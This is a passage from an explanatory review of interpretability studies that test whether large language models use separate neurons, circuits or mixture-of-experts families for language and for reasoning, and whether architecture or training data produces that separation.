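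Their second reply deals with that case better. They repeated the experiment with mean ablation, which keeps A's average of about 99 and removes only the variation around it, and ablating the chosen units still did more damage than ablating random ones. Outliers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect in their study. This may not hold for the lesion that reduced models to gibberish, because sentences differ from non-words in many more ways than a grammatical sentence differs from its ungrammatical counterpart. Repeating that lesion with mean ablation would be a simple and useful check.

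### Units for Chinese and units for English

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Comparing two languages avoids the problem with gibberish, because a model that has lost one can still show what it can do in the other. The result concerns particular languages, so it is not evidence for or against a division between language in general and reasoning, but the study shows how much a finding of double dissociation depends on the method.

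Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction error, which estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were switched off. They then switched off the top neurons for each language and measured the error on 44 new sentences in each. In all 17 models, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the error significantly more for Chinese than for English. Switching off the English neurons raised it significantly more for English in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

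A looser test gives a much more favourable result. For each lesion, the researchers calculated how much more it raised the error in the target language than in the other language, then added the two figures. The sum was significantly above zero in all 17 models, but it can be positive even when only one lesion has the expected effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 8.8 for the Chinese lesion and −4.2 for the English one. Removing the English neurons therefore appeared to hurt Chinese more than English, although the uncertainty range for that figure included zero. Reporting only the sum could make this model appear to have separate neurons for the two languages.

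The result changed again when Wu and colleagues ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they responded to one language than to the other. The English effect became significant in seven, and the Chinese effect, which had appeared in every model, disappeared in two. Their explanation is that a neuron can be very active for a language without the model depending on it. A contrast localizer ranks units by their response in much the same way, so its top-ranked units may not be the ones whose removal would do the most harm.

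## Comparing the neurons, circuits and experts that different tasks use

Researchers can estimate how much each component affects the model's answer on a task, rather than ranking units by their response as a contrast localizer does, and then compare the most important components across tasks. If addition and algebra rely on the same mechanism and grammar relies on another, addition and algebra should share many important components with each other and fewer with grammar. One group has compared neurons, another the connections between components, and a third the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Their conclusions range from a brain-like division of labour to almost no division, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it.

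### Estimating what a neuron contributes

Activation patching measures a neuron's contribution directly. But a large model has around two million MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time would take about two million runs for every pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, using one run on each input and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation.

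Take "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". Let L be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" on the plural sentence, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The attribution of neuron i is

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the plural sentence and zᵢ′ is its activation on the singular one. The gradient, ∂L/∂zᵢ, is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.04. Its attribution is 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1, so swapping in the singular activation should shrink the lead of "are" by about 0.1. A neuron with the same two activations but a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero. Its activation still differs between singular and plural, but the model doesn't use that difference to choose the verb.

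The estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the two activations, which is only roughly true. Hanna and colleagues say this basic version is often inaccurate, so they take the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

Attribution patching, like activation patching and contrast localizers, misses any neuron that has the same activation on both inputs. It therefore finds the neurons that affect which of two answers the model gives, but the model may need many more to do the task.

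### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in four domains, chosen to match four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, and twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a surface absorbs or reflects light from a torch, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly and have different correct answers.

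The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All had further training to follow instructions. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model answered both versions correctly, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs. For each remaining task, they added up each MLP neuron's attributions and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

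The Jaccard index of two lists of neurons is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for pairs from different domains. The gap appeared in all six models.

If two lists have n neurons each and share k of them, the index is k / (2n − k). With 2,000 neurons per list, the 12.9% for tasks from the same domain means about 457 shared neurons, and the 3.0% for tasks from different domains means about 117. Two random lists of 2,000, drawn from two million neurons, would share about 2. Tasks from different domains therefore share far fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but still nearly sixty times as many as expected by chance. Even within a domain, two tasks don't share more than three quarters of the neurons on their lists, so the tasks in a domain don't all use the same block of neurons.

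The contrast also depends on list length. This table's last column gives the overlap that random lists of the same length would have.

| Neurons kept for each task | Same domain | Different domains | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Overlap within a domain is 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the shortest lists, but only 1.4 times for the longest. Han and colleagues conclude that the neurons with the largest attributions are the most specialized, and note that longer lists will overlap more anyway. But chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap. A few thousand neurons per task look fairly specialized, while the much larger group with weaker effects looks mostly general.

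Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

### Switching off one task's neurons during another task

An attribution is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues checked it by ablation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and ran the model on a different task. In that run, they gave the chosen neurons the activations they would have had on the altered version of the problem. When the two tasks came from the same domain, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points. When they came from different domains, it fell by 2.5. (Averaging the six models' separate figures gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

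The next table breaks the results down by domain. The last three columns give the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within / across | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
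| Physical reasoning | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The separation is clearest for language. Ablating language neurons impairs other language tasks but hardly affects reasoning, and ablating reasoning neurons hardly affects language. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where ablation showed the same pattern but the differences were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

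The headline average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks contribute 380 (20 × 19) of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. Some formal reasoning tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so one would expect them to share neurons.

The size of the damage also depends on what replaces the activations. Giving a neuron its activation from the altered problem does more than silence it, because the new value pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B alone, using mean and zero ablation. For language tasks, the fall within the domain shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2 with mean ablation and 8.5 with zero ablation. It shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 and 6.2 respectively for formal reasoning, and from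 14.9 to 1.8 and 3.7 for physical reasoning. The damage was still selective, but the model kept most of its ability. These smaller figures are more relevant to removing a capability by deleting its top neurons.

The repeat also addresses a possible flaw in the main test. Two versions of a physics problem have nearly the same grammar, so a grammar neuron has nearly the same activation on both. Swapping one activation for the other would do no harm, even if the model needed that neuron to understand the problem. Zeroing neurons is a fairer test, and doing this to the top language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.7 points on average.

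This is better evidence than the localizer lesions, which reduced the models to gibberish. In their one example of longer writing, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons zeroed, the model still explained that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made errors of grammar and word form, such as "entangment". With its physical reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. The example covers only one question, and the researchers had to zero 5% of the neurons to make the effect visible.

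### Could the tasks themselves produce the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. For example, social problems mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond only to the topic might therefore produce the same four groups.

Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first tried to recover the four domains from the wording of the prompts alone. Their best measure of similarity, from a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, and vocabulary overlap reached 0.12. They then used regression and found that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The effect was much smaller when they controlled for sentence meaning (a standardized coefficient of 0.14) than when they controlled for vocabulary (0.38).

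These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number, so neurons that help the model choose between digits could appear on the lists for all of these tasks, even if the model worked out the answers in different ways.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. On language tasks, it got both versions right in 77% of pairs. On the three kinds of reasoning, it did so in between 3% and 9% of pairs, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its lists separated language from everything else, but not the kinds of reasoning from one another.

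The researchers take this as evidence that the division appears only in models that can do the tasks. The result suggests that the data alone don't produce the pattern. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show that the division depends on ability. The contrast is also smaller than the researchers claim. They say in their supplement that GPT-2's effect is an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the effect sizes they report are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others.

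### What the neuron lists leave out

Han and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons, but much of the processing needed to follow a sentence or an argument may happen in the attention heads.

They also calculated attributions only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. The model processes "keys" or "Ali just won the competition" at earlier positions, and the lists leave out those steps. If language and social reasoning share machinery for working out who did what to whom, this analysis could easily miss it. The answers are also short, and none of the tasks requires the model to write out a chain of reasoning, the kind of reasoning that people in AI safety most want to monitor.

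The comparison with the brain is looser than the paper's title suggests. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and that they assigned tasks to domains partly from general descriptions of each brain network. They grouped syllogisms with arithmetic, in the domain meant to match the brain network that serves many kinds of demanding tasks. But Kean and colleagues found that judging syllogisms engages areas outside that network. If a model uses the same neurons for syllogisms and arithmetic, it differs from the brain here.

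### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Han and colleagues compared short lists of important neurons. Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits, in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP supplies part of the input to a later one.

The study covered five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, matching pronouns to gender, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks included tracking which object is in which box, naming a country's capital, and choosing a year later than a given one. The five models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

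For each task, the researchers ranked the edges by estimated effect and added them to the circuit in that order until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this recovery as faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's performance, m_C is its performance when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the altered input, and m_∅ is its performance when the whole model runs on the altered input. A circuit with F = 1 does the task as well as the full model, and one with F = 0 contributes nothing.

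The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the circuits for functional tasks. If language had its own network, they should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The median overlap, again measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. Most of these overlaps were well above what random edges would produce, but they didn't divide the tasks into formal and functional. The circuit for comparing years was grouped with three of the grammar tasks, and the circuit for knowing that a rose is a flower was grouped with the tasks about tracking objects and people.

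Every circuit in the study included all of the model's MLPs, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". This backbone runs through the full depth of the model, so it isn't just an early stage for reading words. Removing the edges that all the circuits share cut each circuit's size by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

To check whether the functional tasks overlap with the formal ones simply because they are posed in English, Hanna and colleagues tested one model, Llama-3-8B, on bare sums such as "25 + 3 =", and also tried a task in which a model repeats the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with those for the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, close to the figure for tasks posed in English.

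A division did appear when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task and measured how much of the performance it recovered, which they call cross-task faithfulness. Circuits for formal tasks recovered a median of 11% of the performance on other formal tasks, and circuits for functional tasks recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks all fell into one cluster. The pattern was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of edges.

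Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The first circuit will still perform the second task fairly well if the shared edges contribute most of the performance on that task, but it will fail if they contribute little. Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is informative for this reason, but they note that a circuit can score well on it by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

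Even so, 11% is low. A circuit for one grammar task can do very little of another, so the result shows some similarity among formal tasks but not a common grammar circuit. This fits Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that the overlap between rules of grammar is uneven. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching and reports a shared, highly localized mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" stands in for a missing object later in the sentence ("What did Mary buy?"). It reports no unified mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" and "any" that usually need a negative to license them.

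### Why the two studies disagree

Han and colleagues describe language as a distinct system, while Hanna and colleagues find no single network for it. Part of this difference comes from how the studies define "functional". Hanna and colleagues put factual recall, comparing years and tracking objects into one functional category. If those are separate abilities, we should expect little overlap among the components they use. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting reasoning into three kinds. But both studies treat language as one category, so the definition of "functional" can't explain why they disagree about whether language tasks share components.

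The choice of language tasks probably matters more. Five of Han and colleagues' eight tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural, compared with only two of the five formal tasks in the other study. Three of those five test versions of agreement between a word like "this" or "these" and its noun. A set of tasks dominated by number agreement will make language look more unified.

Another likely reason is that the two groups selected different amounts of the model. Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions. Hanna and colleagues took enough of the model to do the task, typically 1% to 3% of the edges, or around a quarter of the model when they built circuits from neurons. In Han and colleagues' data, overlap within a domain was only 1.4 times the overlap across domains when the selection was widened to 5% of neurons. In the circuit study, overlap was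 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between formal and functional tasks, a ratio that is also about 1.4. The match is partly a coincidence, because edges and neurons aren't comparable units, but it suggests that both groups could be right. The components with the largest effects differ between kinds of task, while the complete mechanism for any one task includes many components that other tasks also use.

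The smallest model in Han and colleagues' study is also three times the size of the largest in the other study. Instruction training may also matter, although Hanna and colleagues expect it to make little difference because earlier work found that it mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. Running one group's method on the other group's models would help settle the question.

### Testing families of experts in Command A+

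A mixture-of-experts model seems a more promising place to look for modules, because its layers are already divided into experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, an openly available model from Cohere. For each token, the model's router chooses 8 of 128 experts, and the model uses about 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters.

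The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for six kinds of text: mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They called the 16 most characteristic experts for each kind a family. They pre-registered the families and their predictions, meaning that they fixed both before switching off any experts, so that they could not later choose groups that happened to look modular.

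Salomone and colleagues then blocked each family of experts, so that the router had to send tokens to other experts. To count as a module, a family had to meet two criteria: blocking it had to damage performance on its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts did, and performance on any other kind of text could be damaged at most a third as much. They applied these criteria once to the raw figures and once in a conservative version that allowed for sampling error.

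The table shows the results. Damage is the rise in the model's average prediction error per token, in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

| Family | Damage to its own text | Threshold from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Raw figures | Conservative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
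| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the conservative test. Three families passed on the raw figures, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 and code missed by 0.009, so the count of three means little. All the families except the general one affected their own kind of text more than random experts did, but most of them were not selective.

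The result for mathematics depended on how the researchers measured damage. When they measured how much probability the model gave to correct solutions, the mathematics family passed on the raw figures. When they had the model solve problems, blocking the family lowered the model's score by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the overlap appears only when the model has to reason, because mathematics and general reasoning share some computation. This is plausible, but the mathematics test had only 25 questions, so 16 points is 4 questions, and the general test had only 80.

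Code showed the opposite pattern. Blocking its family of experts did not change the model's score on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of those problems. Sixty problems are too few to show that the model can program just as well without those experts.

Four-bit compression, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, might have blurred the boundaries between experts. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations on the uncompressed model, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the conservative test. As a positive control, they also ran their method on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The method found the same structure, with a routing overlap of 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49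 and 0.40. The control shows that the method can detect clean families in the routing. However, the reported figures don't show that the ablation test would recognize a real module, and the study has no negative control.

Salomone and colleagues tested each language family's effects only on other languages, and each ability's effects only on other abilities, which limits what the test can show about language and reasoning. The Arabic result shows that the model can lose much of its Arabic without losing as much of its English, but not whether it could still reason. The researchers also didn't look for experts for language in general. They studied only one model and chose experts by how often the router used them, so a different choice of 16 might have produced a cleaner module.

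### What this means for the four claims of separation

All three studies go beyond selective response, the weakest of the four claims, because they measure effects on the model's predictions. A neuron that responds to grammar without affecting the prediction doesn't get a high attribution.

The components with the largest effects on a task are concentrated in a small part of the model, but the complete mechanism is spread more widely. A few thousand neurons are enough to distinguish a language task from an arithmetic one, whereas a circuit that can do a task uses much more of the model, including every MLP.

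Han and colleagues provide the best evidence so far for double dissociation. The evidence is strong for separating language from the other domains taken together, reasonable for formal and physical reasoning, and inconclusive for social reasoning. Their published averages compare each domain with all the others combined, so they don't show that every pair separates. Physical and social reasoning, for instance, could be harder to separate than the averages suggest. The mathematics result in Command A+ is another reason not to assume that one kind of reasoning will separate from another, though it is based on only a few questions.

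None of the studies shows that language and reasoning components are independent, and some of the evidence suggests they are not. Han and colleagues found language neurons in the early layers and the neurons for all four domains in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the model first parses the text and then passes the result to the reasoning components. If so, reasoning depends on language processing even where the two share few neurons. But reasoning suffered little when they ablated the language neurons, which is hard to reconcile with this dependence unless ablating the top 0.1%, chosen for their effect at the last position, left most of the parsing intact.

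## Whether the separation comes from the architecture or the training data

All six models that Han and colleagues studied use partly different neurons for language and for reasoning, but that result doesn't explain why. The cause could be the architecture together with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Both make some solutions more likely than others whatever the data, a tendency called inductive bias. The cause could also be the statistics of the training data, such as whether hard sums usually appear in short, plain sentences. Or it could be the tasks themselves, since parsing a sentence and adding two numbers may need such different computations that any system good at both will keep them apart.

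The source of the separation affects how long a finding about one model stays useful. If it comes from the transformer architecture, the next transformer should separate language and reasoning in much the same way. If it comes from the training data, it could change when a developer adds more code or mathematics.

The effects of corpus statistics and task demands are hard to separate in a language model because its main training task is to predict the corpus. Adding a million worked sums to the corpus changes its statistics and also makes arithmetic more useful for predicting it. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the same sums and the same kinds of sentence but pairing them differently, which changes the statistics but not the abilities the model has to learn.

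### The interference argument

Han and colleagues favour an explanation based on task demands. In their example, a model predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may have to rule out suspects, attribute motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through a window, while also parsing the sentences. If the codes for these kinds of information mix, they may corrupt one another. During training, an update that improves one ability may also disturb neurons that another ability depends on. Separate neurons would protect against both problems.

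Han and colleagues make this argument in words, but a little calculus makes the part about learning more precise. Let L_A and L_B be the model's losses, or prediction errors, on tasks A and B. The gradients g_A and g_B list how fast each loss rises as each weight increases. In plain gradient descent, a training step on task A changes the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, the loss on task B changes by approximately

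ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on A improves B if the dot product is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. When the two tasks use entirely different neurons, every weight has a gradient of zero for at least one of them, so the dot product is zero and training on A does not affect B. No real transformer fully meets this condition, because different tasks share components such as the vectors for common tokens.

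Suppose both tasks depend on a single weight w, which starts at 0, with L_A = (w − 3)² and L_B = (w + 1)². The gradients are −6 and 2. With η = 0.1, a step on task A moves w to 0.6 and lowers L_A from 9 to 5.76. The formula gives a rise in L_B of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. This is lower than the true rise of 1.56, from 1 to 2.56, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. More training can't remove the conflict. The best compromise, w = 1, leaves a loss of 4 on each task, whereas two separate weights could bring both losses to zero.

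If L_B is (w − 2)² instead, its gradient at w = 0 is −4 and the dot product is 24. The same step on task A then lowers L_B from 4 to 1.96, so task B improves without any training examples of its own.

### When sharing is better

Sharing can be the better choice even when two tasks need slightly different weights. Suppose the best weights for A and B differ by d, and the model estimates them from n noisy examples of each task, with noise variance σ². Two separate weights have a total expected squared error of 2σ²/n. One shared weight can average over all 2n examples, which reduces the noise, but it has to compromise between the tasks. Its total error is σ²/n + d²/2, so sharing wins when

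d² < 2σ²/n

With σ² = 4, sharing is better for differences up to about 0.9 when there are ten examples of each task, but only up to about 0.09 when there are a thousand. A real network does much more than average noisy numbers, but the calculation suggests that sharing helps most when tasks are similar and data are scarce. It also suggests that a larger corpus could increase separation even if the tasks stay the same.

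Studies of vision have found both separation and sharing. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues (2022), who trained one network on faces and another of the same design on objects. The face network did worse on objects, and the object network did worse on faces. Han and colleagues note that a single network trained on both tasks formed two distinct subnetworks. By contrast, *Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained to recognize a person's identity also came to represent facial expression, and vice versa. It suggests that syntax and semantics might be complementary in the same way, in which case task demands would favour sharing within language.

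### What the interference argument leaves unexplained

Two tasks can avoid interference without using separate neurons. If their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both tasks use both weights, yet the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for gradients that don't conflict. The argument therefore supports separate directions in the weights at least as well as separate neurons, but Han and colleagues measured neurons.

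The optimizer may help explain why neurons matter. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative, which rescales each weight's update separately. If Adam multiplies the two updates in this example by 1 and 0.5, the sum becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training on task A now affects task B. Rescaling can't create this interference between tasks that use different weights, because each product is still zero. This protection may favor separate neurons, but that hasn't been established for large models.

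Showing that separation would be useful doesn't explain how training produces it. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* distinguishes theories in which modularity has a direct advantage from those in which it is a side effect of evolution. Natural selection can favour organisms whose structure helps them adapt, but gradient descent adjusts a single model to reduce its current loss, whether or not the resulting structure makes later learning easier.

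Training could still produce separation as a side effect. If two tasks push a shared neuron in opposite directions, their updates largely cancel when both tasks appear in the same batch. A neuron that affects only one task gets more consistent updates, so it may learn faster and become more specialized. Researchers could test this by measuring the gradients for language and reasoning at many points in training. Han and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results can't show whether this happened.

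### Selective units in untrained networks

If the architecture alone produced the separation, some sign of it might be visible before training. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for language-selective units in transformers with random weights. In each model, they selected the 4,096 units most selective for sentences over non-words. They then tested the selected units of a small untrained attention network on new material, averaging the results over five random initializations. These units showed the same broad pattern as the language units in trained models, responding most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. Units chosen at random did not.

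The pattern also depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The researchers used byte pair encoding, which keeps common words whole and breaks rare strings into pieces. When they switched to a whole-word tokenizer, the pattern no longer matched the brain's. Developers build a byte pair tokenizer from the frequencies of character sequences in a corpus, so even an "untrained" model that uses one contains some information about English. The result therefore reflects the data as well as the architecture.

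The random features were also useful for predicting text. AlKhamissi and colleagues fed them into a single trainable transformer layer and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The perplexity was 22.2 with the language-selective units as input, 30.5 with the untrained network's final output, and 60.3 with the token vectors alone. Random attention evidently mixes information from different tokens in a way that a later layer can use. But the researchers didn't train a version on randomly chosen units, so it's unclear how much selecting units with the localizer contributed.

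An untrained model can't use grammar, so ablation can't show that its language-selective units are needed for grammar. The experiment supports only the claim that some units respond selectively to language, which is the weakest of the four claims of separation. A useful next step would be to save a model's random starting weights, train the model, and check whether the units that were selective before training are the ones the trained model needs for language.

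Work on vision also shows that selectivity is weak evidence of learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, compared responses to faces with responses to 15 other classes of image. They found face-selective units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, after randomly permuting its weights. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that architecture alone made a network somewhat similar to the human visual system, but that the network's order of processing corresponded to the brain's only after it had learned to categorize real objects.

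### Comparing architectures

*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou et al., 2022) compared how well several untrained architectures predicted the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince*. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one step at a time, did better than untrained transformers. Its average score was about 6.3%, 1.6 points above a four-layer GPT-2 and 0.7 above a four-layer BERT. But random word vectors, which involve no processing of context, did as well as the LSTM. Architecture affected the score, but the LSTM's advantage isn't evidence that it had special machinery for language. A better fit to the brain also doesn't imply a sharper division between language and reasoning.

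State-space models would be a more relevant comparison. They carry information forward in a running state of fixed size, whereas a transformer's attention heads can look back at individual tokens. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) examined how models retrieve information from a prompt. In a transformer, one attention head condenses a segment of the text into a representative token, and a head in a later layer combines these summaries to help choose the answer. This mechanism works imperfectly in transformers and worse in state-space models. Architecture can therefore affect how well a mechanism works, but the study did not test whether state-space models separate grammar from reasoning.

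Sparse connections might also encourage separation. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* simulated networks of genes that had to produce either one pattern of activity or two. Selection for two patterns increased modularity more in networks with fewer connections. A standard transformer doesn't restrict connections this way, because every MLP neuron can read from every entry of the residual stream. Penalizing connections during training might therefore produce clearer modules, but results from gene networks can't show whether this would work in a language model.

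Building separate components into a model doesn't guarantee that language and reasoning will separate. Command A+ has separate experts, yet only the Arabic ones passed Salomone and colleagues' strictest test. They attribute this result to Arabic's distinct script and vocabulary, which the router can use to identify Arabic text. If they are right, a surface feature of the data is part of the cause. But Chinese also has a distinct script and vocabulary, and its experts failed the test, so this explanation is incomplete.

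### Which combinations occur in the data

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that changing the data can change whether a network uses separate neurons for separate variables. Its mathematical model encodes several variables in a set of neurons and must be able to recover them exactly. Neurons can't have negative activity, and the network has to keep its squared activity and squared weights small. Dorrell and colleagues worked out when the solution that minimizes these quantities together uses a separate neuron for each variable.

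Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons can have activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the added 1s keep the activities from going below zero. A mixed neuron has activity s₁ + s₂ + b. Most of the energy terms cancel when the two arrangements are compared, so mixing uses less energy only if b² is less than 1² + 1² = 2.

If both variables are sometimes −1 at once, b has to be 2 and its square is 4, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the data never contain that combination and the sum never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so mixing is more efficient. The result depends on which combinations of extreme values occur. Two variables can be correlated and still get separate neurons if enough of these combinations occur. In one example, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed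 ones.

Similar effects appeared in more complex networks. In one task, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values made the neurons more mixed, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. In another experiment, a network had to track its own position and its displacement from a reward. It used separate neurons for the two when some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but the neurons became mixed when every room had a reward in one of two fixed locations.

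These experiments changed the data while keeping the network's design and task largely the same, so they show that data can cause a difference in separation. But the design also mattered, since independent variables in the pixel task produced separate neurons only when the researchers imposed the constraints on activity and energy. Because the effect of architecture or data can depend on the other, it may be a mistake to ask which one is responsible.

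Applied to text, the theory suggests that a corpus with easy and hard sums in both simple and complicated sentences would encourage separate codes for arithmetic and grammar. A corpus missing some of those combinations, such as hard sums in complicated sentences, might encourage mixing. The frequency of each combination could also matter, because Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to make some errors would ignore very rare cases.

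However, the theory doesn't directly explain Han and colleagues' results. In Dorrell and colleagues' model, a penalty on neural activity drives the separation, and Han and colleagues point out that the training loss of their language models includes no such penalty. Neurons in those models can also have negative activations. Something else must have produced the separation, or training must impose a similar pressure indirectly.

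Dorrell and colleagues also show how an experimenter can mistake a specialized neuron for a mixed one. If a network tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and the experimenter knows about only two, a neuron that encodes only the third will seem to respond to both known objects. In a language model, a neuron that seems to serve both arithmetic and code might similarly encode only an unmeasured variable, such as whether the next token is a digit.

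### Changing goals and missing experience

Research on evolution suggests another way data might matter. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes simulations in which networks evolved to meet a goal. When the goal stayed constant, the networks usually evolved without modules, and even a network that started with modules soon lost them. When the goal kept changing but reused the same sub-goals in new combinations, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. They could then adapt to a new goal by rewiring the connections between modules. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) developed a simpler mathematical model in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* to explain why changing the goal in this way can also speed up evolution.

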